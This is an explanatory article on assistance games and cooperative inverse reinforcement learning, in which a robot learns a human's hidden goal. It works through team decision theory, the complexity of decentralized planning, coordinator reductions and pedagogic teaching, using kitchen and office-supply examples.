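# Cooperation when only some agents know the shared goal

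## What it means to share a goal without knowing it

An agent is anything that chooses actions based on what it observes, such as a person, a robot or a program. Agents share a goal when the same outcome counts as success for all of them, even if some of them do not know what that outcome is. For example, a man helping a friend move into a new flat wants every box to end up in the room where she wants it, but he does not know which room that is. His goal is still fully defined, because her preference determines where each box should go. He has to learn her preferences as they work, by asking her or by watching where she puts the first few boxes.

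Researchers in economics, control theory and AI have built models of such teams. Much current work uses the *assistance game*. In the standard version, summarised in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024), one human and one AI assistant share a reward function (a rule that scores what happens), but only the human knows it, and the assistant must learn it. The mathematics does not require one agent to be a person and the other a machine. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) calls the agent that observes the hidden quantity the *informed agent* and the other the *uninformed agent*, terms that also fit the two friends with the boxes.

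### Hidden goals, hidden facts and conflicting goals

Three other situations resemble the one in the flat, and they call for different models.

Two people search a park for a lost dog. Both know what they want, but each sees only one half of the park. Their private information, meaning what one observes and the other does not, is about the world, not the goal. Economists have a theory of such groups, which they call teams. In *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, Roy Radner (2018) defines a team as decision-makers with common interests and beliefs who control different decisions and may act on different information.

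A couple plans a holiday. Each would rather travel together than alone, but one prefers the coast and the other the mountains. Their goals only partly overlap, so each may gain by not being fully honest with the other. Economists study a similar situation, the principal–agent problem, in which an employer designs pay so that an employee with different goals will still serve the employer's interest. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argue that artificial assistants differ from employees. They reason that a machine has no desires of its own, so any misalignment comes from what it does not know, and that designers who could write down the right reward function could simply program it in. Assuming that the reward function could simply be programmed in is a large assumption for systems that acquire their behaviour in training.

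In a penalty kick, the kicker and the goalkeeper have opposing goals. The kicker knows which corner he is aiming for, and the goalkeeper tries to work it out from the run-up. Like the man watching where the first boxes go, the goalkeeper is doing *goal recognition*, which means inferring an agent's goal from its observed actions. But unlike the woman in the flat, who gains by making her intention easy to read, the kicker gains by hiding his or faking another.

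Formally, a hidden goal can be treated as a hidden fact by adding it to the description of the world as one more thing that somebody cannot see. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) does this. The flat is therefore a special case of the park, but one with useful structure. Either searcher could find out what is in the other half of the park by walking over. The man with the box can learn the goal only from what his friend says and does, so her ordinary actions also give him information about it. She also sees everything he sees and knows the goal besides, whereas each searcher lacks something that the other has. Because of this one-sidedness, planning for such a team takes much less computation than planning for teams in general.

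### Serving a want and copying it

A machine that learns what a person wants can help the person get it or start wanting the same thing for itself, and the two are easy to confuse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example about coffee. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is a family of methods that infer a reward function from observed behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is at least roughly optimal. A robot using such a method could watch someone in the morning and learn that the person wants coffee. If the robot then adopts the inferred reward function as its own, it will want coffee too, and it will compete with the person for the last cup. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this by fixing the robot's objective as the person's reward, so that learning changes only the robot's estimate of what that reward is.

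The distinction still matters when it is clear who the drink is for. Suppose a robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the person wants tea and a 40 per cent chance that they want coffee. The right drink earns a reward of 1, the wrong one earns 0, and asking first reduces the reward by 0.1. A robot that adopts "serve tea" as its own goal, because tea is its best guess, expects 1 from making tea and 0.9 from asking first, so it does not ask. A robot rewarded according to the person's true reward function expects 0.6 from making tea and 0.9 from asking first, so it asks. Both robots have the same information, but only the second receives less reward when its guess is wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue more generally that because one reward function scores both players, the human has an incentive to teach and the robot has an incentive to learn, even though the objective mentions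 neither.

### Two cooks and two recipes

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses a running example in which a person and a robot prepare a meal together. The meal is either a sandwich, which takes 1 unit of meat and 2 of bread, or a tomato soup, which takes 1 of meat, 1 of bread and 2 of tomatoes. Only the person knows which, and the robot starts out treating the two as equally likely. At each time step, each cook prepares one unit of one ingredient, or nothing. Both score 1 if they end with the right dish and 0 otherwise.

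The person is not allowed to name the dish. Malik and colleagues impose this rule to imitate how hard it is for people to specify what they want. The rule would be silly in a real kitchen, but it is less silly for someone who wants a house that looks right and could not list what "right" involves.

In the version that Malik and colleagues tested with human participants, the cooks had two steps, and in each step the person saw the robot's move before choosing her own. Each cook can make at most two units, so together they can make at most four. The soup needs all four, so a single wrong ingredient ruins it. The sandwich needs three, so one cook must do nothing for one step. Neither cook can finish either dish alone.

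This kitchen example illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. The *state* is the current situation, here the amount of each ingredient already made and the number of steps that have passed. An *action* is one move: meat, bread, tomato or nothing. The *reward* is the number that both cooks receive. A *policy* is a rule that maps what an agent has observed to an action, and a *joint policy* is a set of policies, one for each agent. The person "knows" the dish only in the sense that her policy may take it as an input. For example, her policy could be "if soup, start with meat; if sandwich, start with bread." The robot's policy can depend only on what each cook has made so far.

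The robot's *belief* is its probability distribution over the possible goals. Bayes' rule governs how the belief changes after an observation. Each goal's old probability (the *prior*) gets multiplied by the *likelihood*, the probability that the observed action would have occurred if that were the goal, and the results are then rescaled to sum to 1:

$$b'(\theta) = \frac{b(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} b(\theta')\,P(a \mid \theta')}$$

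Here $\theta$ is a possible goal, $a$ is the observed action, $b$ is the old belief and $b'$ is the new belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bayes' Theorem* describes the likelihood as the degree to which a hypothesis predicts the data.

Suppose the robot considers the two recipes equally likely and assumes that the person makes her first move by picking at random among the units on her recipe. Bread accounts for two of the sandwich's three units and one of the soup's four. If she makes bread, the sandwich gets ½ × ⅔ = ⅓ and the soup gets ½ × ¼ = ⅛, which rescale to a belief in the sandwich of 8/11, or about 73 per cent. Meat would raise that belief only to 4/7, or about 57 per cent, because both recipes call for one unit of it. A tomato would make the robot certain that the recipe is soup, because the sandwich contains no tomato.

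The robot based the likelihoods on the policy it attributed to the person. If the robot had assumed that she starts with bread whatever she is making, starting with bread would have been equally likely under both recipes, and its belief would have stayed at one half. What an action reveals about the goal therefore depends on how the observer thinks the actor chooses. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) calls this dependence a distinctive feature of assistance games.

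A *best response* is the policy that earns the most while the other agent's policy stays fixed. It can earn much less than the team's best joint policy. Suppose the robot always makes bread twice. Two units of bread rule out the soup, so the person can't earn a point when she wants soup. When she wants a sandwich, she earns the point by adding one unit of meat and then doing nothing. "Meat, then nothing" for both dishes is therefore a best response. If her policy is fixed there instead, her moves are the same for both dishes, so the robot can't learn from them which one she wants. It also can't supply the soup's other three units in two moves, so making bread twice is its best response. Neither cook can do better by changing policy alone, and they make the right dish half the time. To succeed more often, they need a joint policy in which her moves depend on the dish she wants.

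### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game as a list of six items,

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

where H stands for the human and R, as a superscript, for the robot.

| Symbol | What it stands for | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ | the possible states of the world, which both agents see | units made so far, steps gone |
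| $A^H, A^R$ | the actions open to each agent | meat, bread, tomato, nothing |
| $T$ | the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | each cook's unit joins the pile, with no chance involved |
| $\Theta$ | the possible values of the goal parameter θ, which only the human observes | sandwich, soup |
| $R$ | the reward for a state and a pair of actions, given θ | 1 if the cooks finish the dish θ, otherwise 0 |
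| $P_0$ | the probability of each starting state and goal | empty counter, each dish ½ |
| $\gamma$ | the discount factor, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less | 1, if nobody minds waiting |

Play begins with a random draw of the starting state and θ from $P_0$. The human sees θ. At every step both agents see the state and choose their actions, both receive the same reward, each sees what the other did, and $T$ yields the next state. The value of a joint policy $(\pi^H, \pi^R)$ is the total discounted reward that it brings on average,

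$$J(\pi^H, \pi^R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right],$$

and an optimal joint policy is one that makes $J$ as large as possible.

The robot receives the reward only in the sense that the reward scores its policy. It does not observe the reward during the game, and its policy may depend only on the history of states and actions. If it could observe the reward, it could often infer the goal. In the repeated version by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the assistant learns its reward after each round, and the hidden preference may change between rounds. In the original game, θ stays the same throughout. The order of moves also varies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues let both agents act at once, while in the game of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac the human moves first and the robot sees her action before it responds.

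The goal parameter can contain much more than the name of a dish. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) allows it to be any information that encodes the shared task, such as the set of tests a piece of software should pass.

### What both agents must know beforehand

The strongest assumption in the list is that both agents know $P_0$. So besides knowing the actual goal, the human knows how likely the robot thought each goal was before anything happened. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac explain that, for any given human policy, either agent can then compute the robot's current belief. This lets the human choose her actions based partly on what the robot will conclude from them.

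The kitchen example shows what can go wrong when the person misjudges the robot's prior. She assumes the robot starts from even odds, but it has cooked in a house where nine meals in ten were soup. She wants a sandwich and makes bread, which she thinks raises the robot's probability for the sandwich to 73 per cent. With the robot's actual prior, the sandwich has a weight of 1/10 × ⅔ and the soup 9/10 × ¼, so the probability of the sandwich is only 8/35, or 23 per cent. The robot therefore reaches for a tomato to make soup, although she thinks she has made her goal clear.

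Matching priors are not quite enough either. If both start from even odds but she wrongly thinks that the robot expects soup, she may spend a move correcting a mistake it never made. So each must know the prior, know that the other knows it, and so on without end. Philosophers and game theorists call this *common knowledge*. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) explicitly assumes, in its version of the assistance game, that the parameters of the prior are common knowledge between human and robot. Real agents seldom have knowledge this complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Common Knowledge* mentions weaker notions, including approximate common knowledge and common belief, as more plausible models of what agents know.

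The assumption is older than assistance games. Mahajan and Yüksel's *Team Decision Theory* requires the members of a team to agree on the probability model as well as the goal. This is reasonable in their example of power grid controllers, because engineers can give every controller the same model. It is much less reasonable for a person and a household robot that have just met.

The standard game also assumes that the informed agent knows the goal. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) drops this assumption. In its setup, a person chooses repeatedly among options of unknown worth and learns what she likes from the rewards, while the robot sees her choices but not the rewards. A person who orders the same dish twice in a new restaurant may be expressing a preference or may still be making up her mind, and a robot that assumes her tastes are settled will misread her if she is still deciding.

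### Where the model comes from

The idea of a team with one goal and scattered information comes from the economics of organisations. Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, proposed the team as a particularly simple form of organisation with which to begin studying the subject scientifically. Radner and Marschak (1955) took up the mathematics in *Team Decision Problems*, a discussion paper whose journal version appeared in 1962. Radner's best-known early result, as *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* recounts it, concerns teams whose uncertain quantities all follow bell curves and whose penalty for error grows with the square of the error. Such a team does as well as it can if each member's action is a linear function of what they have observed. These problems are static, meaning that no member adjusts after seeing a colleague act.

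*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2000) models cooperation over time. It starts from the *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), in which one agent acts step by step in a world whose state it sees only in part, and extends it to several agents. Each agent has its own observations, and their actions jointly determine the next state and the reward. The paper calls this model a decentralized POMDP, now usually written Dec-POMDP, and proves that finding good joint policies for it is far harder than solving the one-agent problem. One of its examples is two robots pushing a box together when both know where it should go.

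In Fern and colleagues' *hidden-goal Markov decision process*, an assistant sees the whole state of the world and every action of the agent it is helping, but not which goal the agent has picked from a finite list. The goals might be dishes to cook or folders to find on a computer. The assistant's objective is the agent's own total reward. The agent's policy, which need not be good, is fixed in the model, so the assistant plans around it as part of the environment.

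Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treated the person as a second player who also chooses a policy, rather than as part of the environment. They called this *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), though it is now usually called an "assistance game". Making the person a player gives her a reason to teach. Because she shares the robot's reward, she may give up a little of it now so that the robot learns what she wants sooner. For years researchers could study this only in games with fewer than twenty possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues have since built a house-building game in a version of the video game Minecraft, with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals.

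## Planning for a team in which one agent knows the goal

How hard it is to compute an optimal joint policy before anyone acts depends mostly on who sees what.

### Why separate observations make planning hard

A single agent that sees only part of the world can condense everything it has observed into a belief about the current state and plan from that belief. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) explains why this stops working with two agents. Each must predict what its partner will do, which depends on observations that only the partner has made. So each needs a belief about the partner's observations, the partner needs a belief about that belief, and so on.

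Garrido-Merchán's example has two rescuers and a victim who is equally likely to be behind the left or the right door. Each rescuer gets a private signal that is correct 80 per cent of the time, and each must enter a door. They score 10 points if both pick the right door and −10 if both pick the wrong one. If they lose 2 points for splitting up, they should both follow their signals, which averages 0.64 × 10 − 0.04 × 10 − 0.32 × 2 = 5.36. If they lose 20 for splitting up, following the signals averages −0.4, and they do better to ignore both signals and always enter the same door, which averages 0. A planner who saw both signals would average 6 in either case. The right use of one rescuer's signal depends on what the other does with a signal she cannot see, so a planner has to choose both rescuers' rules together.

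The number of pairs grows very fast with the number of rounds. With one round, two possible signals and two doors, each rescuer has 4 possible rules, which makes 16 pairs. In a longer search, each round brings a new signal, and a rule may depend on all the signals so far. Two rounds allow 4,096 pairs, three allow about 268 million, and four allow more than 10<sup>18</sup>. The number of rules grows exponentially with the number of signal histories, which itself grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

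Bernstein and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always keep the work manageable, even if it avoids going through all the pairs. They studied the yes-or-no question of whether a given team has a joint policy worth at least some amount K within a fixed number of steps. For two or more agents, this question is *NEXP-complete*. NEXP, short for nondeterministic exponential time, is roughly the class of questions for which a proposed "yes" can be checked in exponential time, in this case by checking a joint policy. "Complete" means that the question is in NEXP and that every other question in NEXP can be translated into it efficiently, so it is among the hardest of them.

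This rules out any algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the size of the problem. Seuken and Zilberstein (2008), in *Formal models and algorithms for decentralized decision making under uncertainty*, report that most complexity theorists expect such problems to need doubly exponential time in the worst case, although nobody had proved it. A quantity that grows as 2 to the power 2<sup>n</sup> is about 4 billion at n = 5 and has 309 digits at n = 10. By comparison, exact algorithms for a POMDP, the one-agent problem, take singly exponential time at worst, and a single agent that sees the whole state can plan in polynomial time.

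The proof also shows why the problem is hard. Bernstein and colleagues start with a puzzle known to be NEXP-complete, in which a large square grid must be covered with tiles from a given set so that neighbouring tiles match. They turn it into a game for two agents. The environment picks two squares at random and shows each agent only one of them, and each agent chooses a tile for its square. The agents lose a point if the squares are the same and the tiles differ, or if the squares are neighbours and the tiles clash. An agent that saw both squares could choose a matching pair on the spot. Agents that see one each can be sure of not losing only if they have agreed beforehand on a valid tiling of the whole grid. For a grid of 1,024 by 1,024, the environment needs 40 steps to pick the squares, but a policy that never loses must contain a tile for each of more than a million squares.

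Letting the agents communicate does not remove the difficulty of planning. Seuken and Zilberstein show that a model with messages can be rewritten as one without them by treating each message as an action, so the worst-case complexity is the same. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, found that communication also left the worst-case complexity unchanged in every narrower class they studied, including some that are solvable in polynomial time. Messages can raise a team's score, but the planner still has to decide which ones to send. Liu, You and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, point out that even if the agents share everything without penalty, the problem is still a POMDP, which is hard in general.

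### A coordinator who sees only what both agents see

One shortcut is to fix one agent's policy, find the other's best response, and alternate between the agents until neither can improve the result alone. Control theorists call this the person-by-person approach. It can stop at a poor result, as with the two cooks who each play a best response but make the right dish only half the time.

Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, plan for both agents together by imagining a coordinator who sees only the *common information*, what every agent sees. The coordinator gives each agent a *prescription*, a rule that maps the agent's private information to an action, such as "enter the door that your signal indicates". The coordinator cannot sensibly order a rescuer through a particular door, because the better door depends on a signal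 the coordinator has not seen. The agents apply their prescriptions mechanically. Anything that all the agents then see is added to the common information, and the coordinator issues new prescriptions.

The coordinator does not have to exist, because its choices depend only on what all the agents see, so each agent can work them out alone. The coordinator can also reproduce any joint policy by handing out the policy's rules step by step. The best coordinator and the best joint policy therefore achieve the same expected reward. Since the coordinator is a single decision-maker who sees only part of the state, the team's problem is a POMDP.

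Nayyar and colleagues give a small example of how the coordinator reduces the search. Two controllers each see one shared bit and one private bit, and each chooses one of two actions. Each controller has 16 possible rules, so a brute-force search compares 256 pairs. The coordinator sees the shared bit first, so it needs to compare only 16 pairs of prescriptions for each value of that bit, or 32 in total.

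This does not contradict the NEXP result, because the coordinator's hidden state must include everything any agent knows privately. In a long rescue, that means every signal each rescuer has received, and the list grows each round.

In an assistance game, the list of private information does not grow, because it contains only θ, which the human observes once and which never changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied the coordinator argument to this case. The hidden state is the state of the world together with θ, so the POMDP has |S|·|Θ| hidden states. In the two-step kitchen, if both cooks move at once, the counter and the clock can be in 46 situations: 1 at the start, 10 after the first step and 35 after the second. With two recipes, that makes 92 hidden states. The human's prescription names one action for each recipe, while the robot's is a single action because the robot has no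 private information.

The coordinator sees the counter and both cooks' moves, so it is unsure only about θ. The robot sees the same things and therefore has the same belief. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that some optimal joint policy depends only on the current state and the robot's belief. The belief is a *sufficient statistic*, a summary that keeps everything in the history that matters for the decision. In the kitchen it is one number, the probability of the sandwich. If two histories lead to the same counter, time and probability, the cooks can continue in the same way after both.

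Updating the robot's belief about the goal requires knowing how likely the person is to make each move under each possible goal. The coordinator knows this because it wrote the rule she follows. The person knows the robot's prior, so she can compute its belief exactly, and the regress of beliefs about beliefs ends early.

### Too many rules to choose from

The coordinator has few hidden states to consider but a great many possible actions. The person's rule assigns one of |A<sup>H</sup>| actions to each of |Θ| goals, and the robot takes one of |A<sup>R</sup>| actions, which gives

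$$|A^H|^{|\Theta|}\cdot|A^R|$$

combinations at each step. With four actions for each cook and two recipes, there are 4² × 4 = 64. Each extra recipe multiplies the number by four, so ten recipes give more than four million.

Malik and colleagues removed the exponential factor with a method that uses *conditional plans* for the robot. A conditional plan σ consists of a first action $a^R$ and, for every move $a^H$ the person might make, a follow-up plan $v(a^H)$. The algorithm records each plan's value for each combination of state and goal, written $\alpha_\sigma(s,\theta)$. The plan "make bread twice", for instance, has a value of 1 if the dish is a sandwich and 0 if it is soup, so its expected value is ½ when the two dishes are equally likely.

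The algorithm works backwards from the last step. By the time it evaluates a plan, it already knows the value of every follow-up. It can therefore compute what each of the person's moves is worth to her, given the robot's plan:

$$Q^H(s,\theta,a^H;\sigma)=\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a^H,a^R)\,\alpha_{v(a^H)}(s',\theta).$$

The standard method would now try every rule δ that she could follow. But the team's expected value is a weighted sum with one term per goal, and her action for soup appears only in the soup term. The best rule therefore consists of the best action for each goal, found separately:

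$$\max_{\delta}\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,Q^H(s,\theta,\delta(\theta);\sigma)=\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,\max_{a^H}Q^H(s,\theta,a^H;\sigma).$$

The maximum on the right does not depend on the belief $b$, so the algorithm can take it while computing the plan's value. A *Bellman update* is the step that computes a plan's value from the values of its continuations. If the reward depends only on the state and the goal, the modified version is

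$$\alpha_\sigma(s,\theta)=R(s;\theta)+\gamma\,\max_{a^H}\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a^H,a^R)\,\alpha_{v(a^H)}(s',\theta).$$

The separation depends on the person knowing both s and θ, so that she never has to choose one action to suit several hidden possibilities. It also depends on σ already fixing how the robot responds to each move, so that changing what she does when the goal is soup cannot change the robot's response to the move she makes when the goal is a sandwich. What the robot should infer from her moves matters later, when the algorithm compares plans.

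One plan for the robot, when both cooks move at once, is to make meat first, then a tomato if she has just made a tomato and bread otherwise. The table gives the value of each of her first moves, assuming she then makes the best second move.

| Her first move | If she wants a sandwich | If she wants soup |
|---|---|---|
| meat | 0 | 0 |
| bread | 1 | 0 |
| tomato | 0 | 1 |
| nothing | 1 | 0 |

The largest number in each column is 1, so the plan is worth 1 whatever the robot believes. This calculation uses 8 table entries, whereas the standard method would consider 16 rules. With ten recipes, it would use 40 entries instead of more than a million rules. At each step, the planner chooses among the robot's four actions instead of 64 combinations.

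To allow for a person who makes mistakes, Malik and colleagues keep the same update but replace the maximum with an average over her moves, weighted by how likely she is to make each one. They require only that these probabilities depend on the values $Q^H$. In one common model, the probability of a move is proportional to $e^{\beta Q^H}$, where a higher β means fewer mistakes. At β = 3, a person who wants soup would make the tomato first about 87 per cent of the time.

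In 2018, Malik and colleagues timed both methods on a version of the kitchen with two ingredients, which gave each cook three possible actions.

| Possible recipes | Standard exact method | With the modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 395 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | out of memory | 0.16 s |
| 5 | out of memory | 0.22 s |
| 6 | out of memory | 0.31 s |

The computer had 16 gigabytes of memory. A newer one would change the running times but do little about their growth as recipes are added. With two recipes, the standard method chooses among 27 combinations at each step. A two-step plan needs a first choice and a follow-up for each of the person's three moves, so there are 27⁴, or about 530,000, plans before the algorithm discards any. Three recipes give 43 million plans, and four give 3.5 billion. With the modified update, there are 81 plans in all three cases.

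Extra actions slow planning more than extra goals do. With a third ingredient, the standard method had not finished after two hours, and the new one took five seconds, far longer than it needed for six recipes with two ingredients. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already warned that the reduced problem could still be very challenging, since POMDPs are themselves difficult. Researchers use approximate methods when the possible goals are as numerous as the possible houses in a building game.

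### When the better-informed agent is also unsure

The assistance game gives one agent complete knowledge. In *Optimally Solving Two-Agent Decentralized POMDPs Under One-Sided Information Sharing*, Xie, Dibangoye and Buffet (2020) ask how much of the reduction in planning effort remains without that knowledge. In their model, neither agent sees the true state, but one sees everything the other sees and does. This is roughly the position of a manager who can read all of an assistant's notes but does not know what the client wants.

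The better-informed agent can provably act optimally using only its belief about the world, but the other agent needs a probability distribution over what the first one believes. Suppose the cook is preparing a meal for a guest and receives messages about the dish, each correct 80 per cent of the time. Her first move shows the robot that the first message said soup. She then receives a second message that the robot does not hear. The robot should now give a 68 per cent chance that the messages agreed, making her 94 per cent sure of soup, and a 32 per cent chance that they conflicted, returning her to even odds. If she knew the dish for certain, the robot would need only an ordinary belief about the dish, as in the assistance game.

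Xie and colleagues also extend Malik and colleagues' update to this setting, with a step that takes polynomial time in the number of beliefs considered. They tested it on adapted standard problems, including one in which two agents listen at two doors to find out which hides a tiger and which a treasure. Their fastest exact run on that problem took 2.3 seconds, compared with 491.5 seconds for a version that stored values in a more general form. The fast version saved memory by keeping only the last few observations. With some shorter memories, its lower bound on the value exceeded its upper bound, so its answer could not be trusted. Across the tests, one-sided problems were much harder than those with a fully visible state and much easier than general Dec-POMDPs.

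Liu and colleagues look for tractable cases among teams that can share information at a cost. They call a problem *quasi-classical* if each agent knows whatever the agents who influence it knew when they acted. For several such problems, they give algorithms that come as close to the optimum as desired in quasi-polynomial time, which grows roughly like $n^{\log n}$, faster than any polynomial but far slower than an exponential. The guarantee requires, among other conditions, that the team's combined observations be informative about the state and that agents decide what to share based on the information they already have in common. Without the quasi-classical property, the problem is PSPACE-hard even when the other conditions hold.

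An assistance game is not quasi-classical by this definition, because the person's first move affects what the robot sees next and the robot does not know the θ behind that move. Planning for it takes less computation for a different reason, which is that only the person has private information and that information never grows. Both results concern exact or near-exact planning, and more information does not always help an approximate algorithm. In one ten-step grid-world test, Liu and colleagues' agents scored 0.73 with no extra sharing and 0.15 with full sharing. An optimal team could always ignore the extra information, so the drop must come from the algorithm.

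### One programmer for both agents

All these methods compute a policy for the human and a policy for the robot together, but a designer can install only the robot's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the optimal pair is the best the human and robot can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human observes θ, and that finding it is not the same as building an assistant that works with real people. *A Unified Approach to Dynamic Decision Problems with Asymmetric Information Part I* (Tavafoghi, Ouyang and Teneketzis, 2018) states the assumption explicitly: every agent knows the others' strategies, but not their private observations. If the robot doesn't know the human's strategy, it has no correct likelihood to use in Bayes' rule.

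The kitchen example shows how this can make a team fail, even when the person is fully competent. In the plan worked out above, the robot makes meat and then answers a tomato with a tomato, while a person who wants soup makes a tomato and then bread. Under a second joint policy, which is just as good, the robot makes meat and then bread whatever happens, and a person who wants soup makes two tomatoes. Each pair gets every dish right. But if the second robot cooks with the first person, their soup has two units of bread and only one tomato. The opposite pairing produces three tomatoes and no bread. Either mixed team can still make the sandwich, so it succeeds half the time.

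Testing each pair on its own would not reveal the problem, so Garrido-Merchán recommends *cross-play*, which means pairing agents from separate training runs and measuring how well they perform together. A designer can also compute the robot's best response to a realistic model of how people behave, rather than the optimal pair, using Malik and colleagues' version for imperfect humans. The value of the optimal joint policy is then an upper limit. How close a person and a robot come to it depends partly on whether they share a convention that nobody programmed into both of them.

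## Teaching the goal through action

A *pedagogic action* is one that the informed agent chooses partly to teach the other agent about the goal. The woman moving into a new flat might first carry a box of files to the study, even though the kitchen boxes are nearer the door, to show her friend where the rest of the files go. If she would have picked the same box even with him out at the van, she is only doing the task, although he may still learn something from watching her.

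Unlike the words used in explicit instruction, an action such as carrying a box has no agreed meaning. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, argue that an action gets its meaning from what it would ordinarily achieve. An observer first interprets a movement as an attempt to get something done, and a demonstrator plans with that interpretation in mind. For example, a father showing his daughter how to tie her shoes goes slowly and exaggerates the loops, but he still ties the shoes. *Show or Tell?* (2020) found that, in a cooperative teaching game, teaching in words suffered more than demonstration when teacher and learner did not perceive the same things, but demonstrations were less likely to convey nuanced information.

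In *optimal teaching*, also called machine teaching, the objective is the learner's accuracy, and the teacher looks for the examples that best train a given learner. Suppose a learner has to find a cut-off among the whole numbers from 1 to 100. A teacher who knows that the cut-off is 38 needs only two examples, 37 on one side and 38 on the other. A learner who asks its own questions and halves the range each time needs about seven. The *teaching dimension* of a set of possible lessons is the number of well-chosen examples needed to teach the hardest one, which here is two. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that efficient learning is the aim of optimal teaching but only a by-product in an assistance game. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) use the same idea in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, where the human informs the robot only to the extent that doing so makes it a better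 collaborator.

### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues work out how much a person should give up to teach a robot what she wants. In their example, a person wants office supplies, and a paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. She first makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot, which initially treats every value of θ as equally likely, sees what she has made and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

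If she ignored the robot, she would earn 2(1 − θ) from two staples, 2θ from two paperclips and 1 from one of each. She would make two staples when θ is below ½ and two paperclips when it is above. Making one of each would be optimal only at exactly ½, where all three options earn the same.

Suppose the robot expects her to behave like this. Because the reward is linear in θ, the robot needs only the mean of its belief about θ, $m$. It expects a reward of 90(1 − $m$) from staples, 90$m$ from paperclips and 50 from an even split, so it should split evenly whenever $m$ lies between 4/9 and 5/9. If she makes two staples, it concludes that θ is below ½, with a mean of ¼, and makes 90 staples. If she makes one of each, it concludes that θ is ½ and makes 50 of each.

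She can work all this out, so she can choose her move by the total it leads to.

| She makes | The robot then makes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| two staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| one of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| two paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ |

One of each is best when 51 is at least as large as both 92θ and 92(1 − θ), so when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.446 and 0.554. At θ = 0.49, choosing one of each loses 0.02 on her own turn (1 instead of 1.02) but gains 4.1 on the robot's turn (50 instead of 45.9).

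The robot has no reason to change its replies once she does this. One of each now means that θ is in the middle band, whose mean is still ½, and two staples mean that θ is below 41/92, with a mean of about 0.22. So the two policies are best responses to each other.

The example proves a theorem about *apprenticeship games*, in which the robot first learns from the human and then acts alone. Write $\pi^E$ for the expert policy of maximising immediate reward and **br** for a best response. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that in some of these games

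$$\mathbf{br}(\mathbf{br}(\pi^E)) \neq \pi^E.$$

The theorem means that even if the robot responds as well as it can to an expert, the human may do better by not acting like one, but it does not guarantee a large difference. In the office-supplies game, only about 11 per cent of the possible values of θ fall in the middle band, and averaged over all values, teaching raises the total from 69 to about 69.27.

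In the same game, pedagogic action differs from optimal teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019) note in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that the shared payoff in a demonstration game can be either the reward the robot later earns or the accuracy of its inference. A teacher who wanted only to minimize the average squared error of the robot's estimate of θ would divide the range into equal thirds and make one of each throughout the middle third. The robot's best replies would be the same as before.

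| She makes one of each when θ is | Typical error in the robot's estimate | Average total reward |
|---|---|---|
| exactly ½ | 0.144 | 69.00 |
| between 41/92 and 51/92 | 0.122 | 69.27 |
| between ⅓ and ⅔ | 0.096 | 68.11 |

The optimal teacher leaves the robot best informed but gets a lower total than a person who doesn't teach. If θ is 0.35, for example, the teacher makes one of each, which leads to a total of 51, while two staples would have led to 59.8. The robot has only three possible replies, and a more exact estimate of θ helps only if it leads to a better reply.

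### Tomatoes for soup, nothing for a sandwich

In the kitchen game from the earlier sections, the person has to teach and cook at the same time. In the optimal solution that Malik and colleagues computed, the robot starts with meat, which both recipes need. A person who wants soup prepares a tomato, and a person who wants a sandwich does nothing.

In the two-step version, each of these moves leaves only one possible recipe, because the sandwich has no tomato and only the sandwich leaves the cooks a spare move. Waiting therefore does not hurt the team's result, but a cook who ignored the robot would have no reason to start by waiting. The obvious first step, bread, also works with the robot whose plan the previous section evaluated, but only because that robot already treats bread as a sign of the sandwich. Both recipes use bread, so another robot could reasonably take it as a sign of either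 one.

Malik and colleagues compared this solution with a pair in which the person ignores the robot's need to learn. She picks at random among the three ingredients if she wants soup, and between meat and bread if she wants a sandwich. If the robot knows this and sees her pick bread, it calculates a probability of ½ ÷ (½ + ⅓), or 60 per cent, that she wants a sandwich. If it acts on that guess and makes more bread, it ruins the dish whenever she wanted soup. Across versions with different numbers of recipes, the non-pedagogic pair failed up to half the time, while the pedagogic pair always made the right dish.

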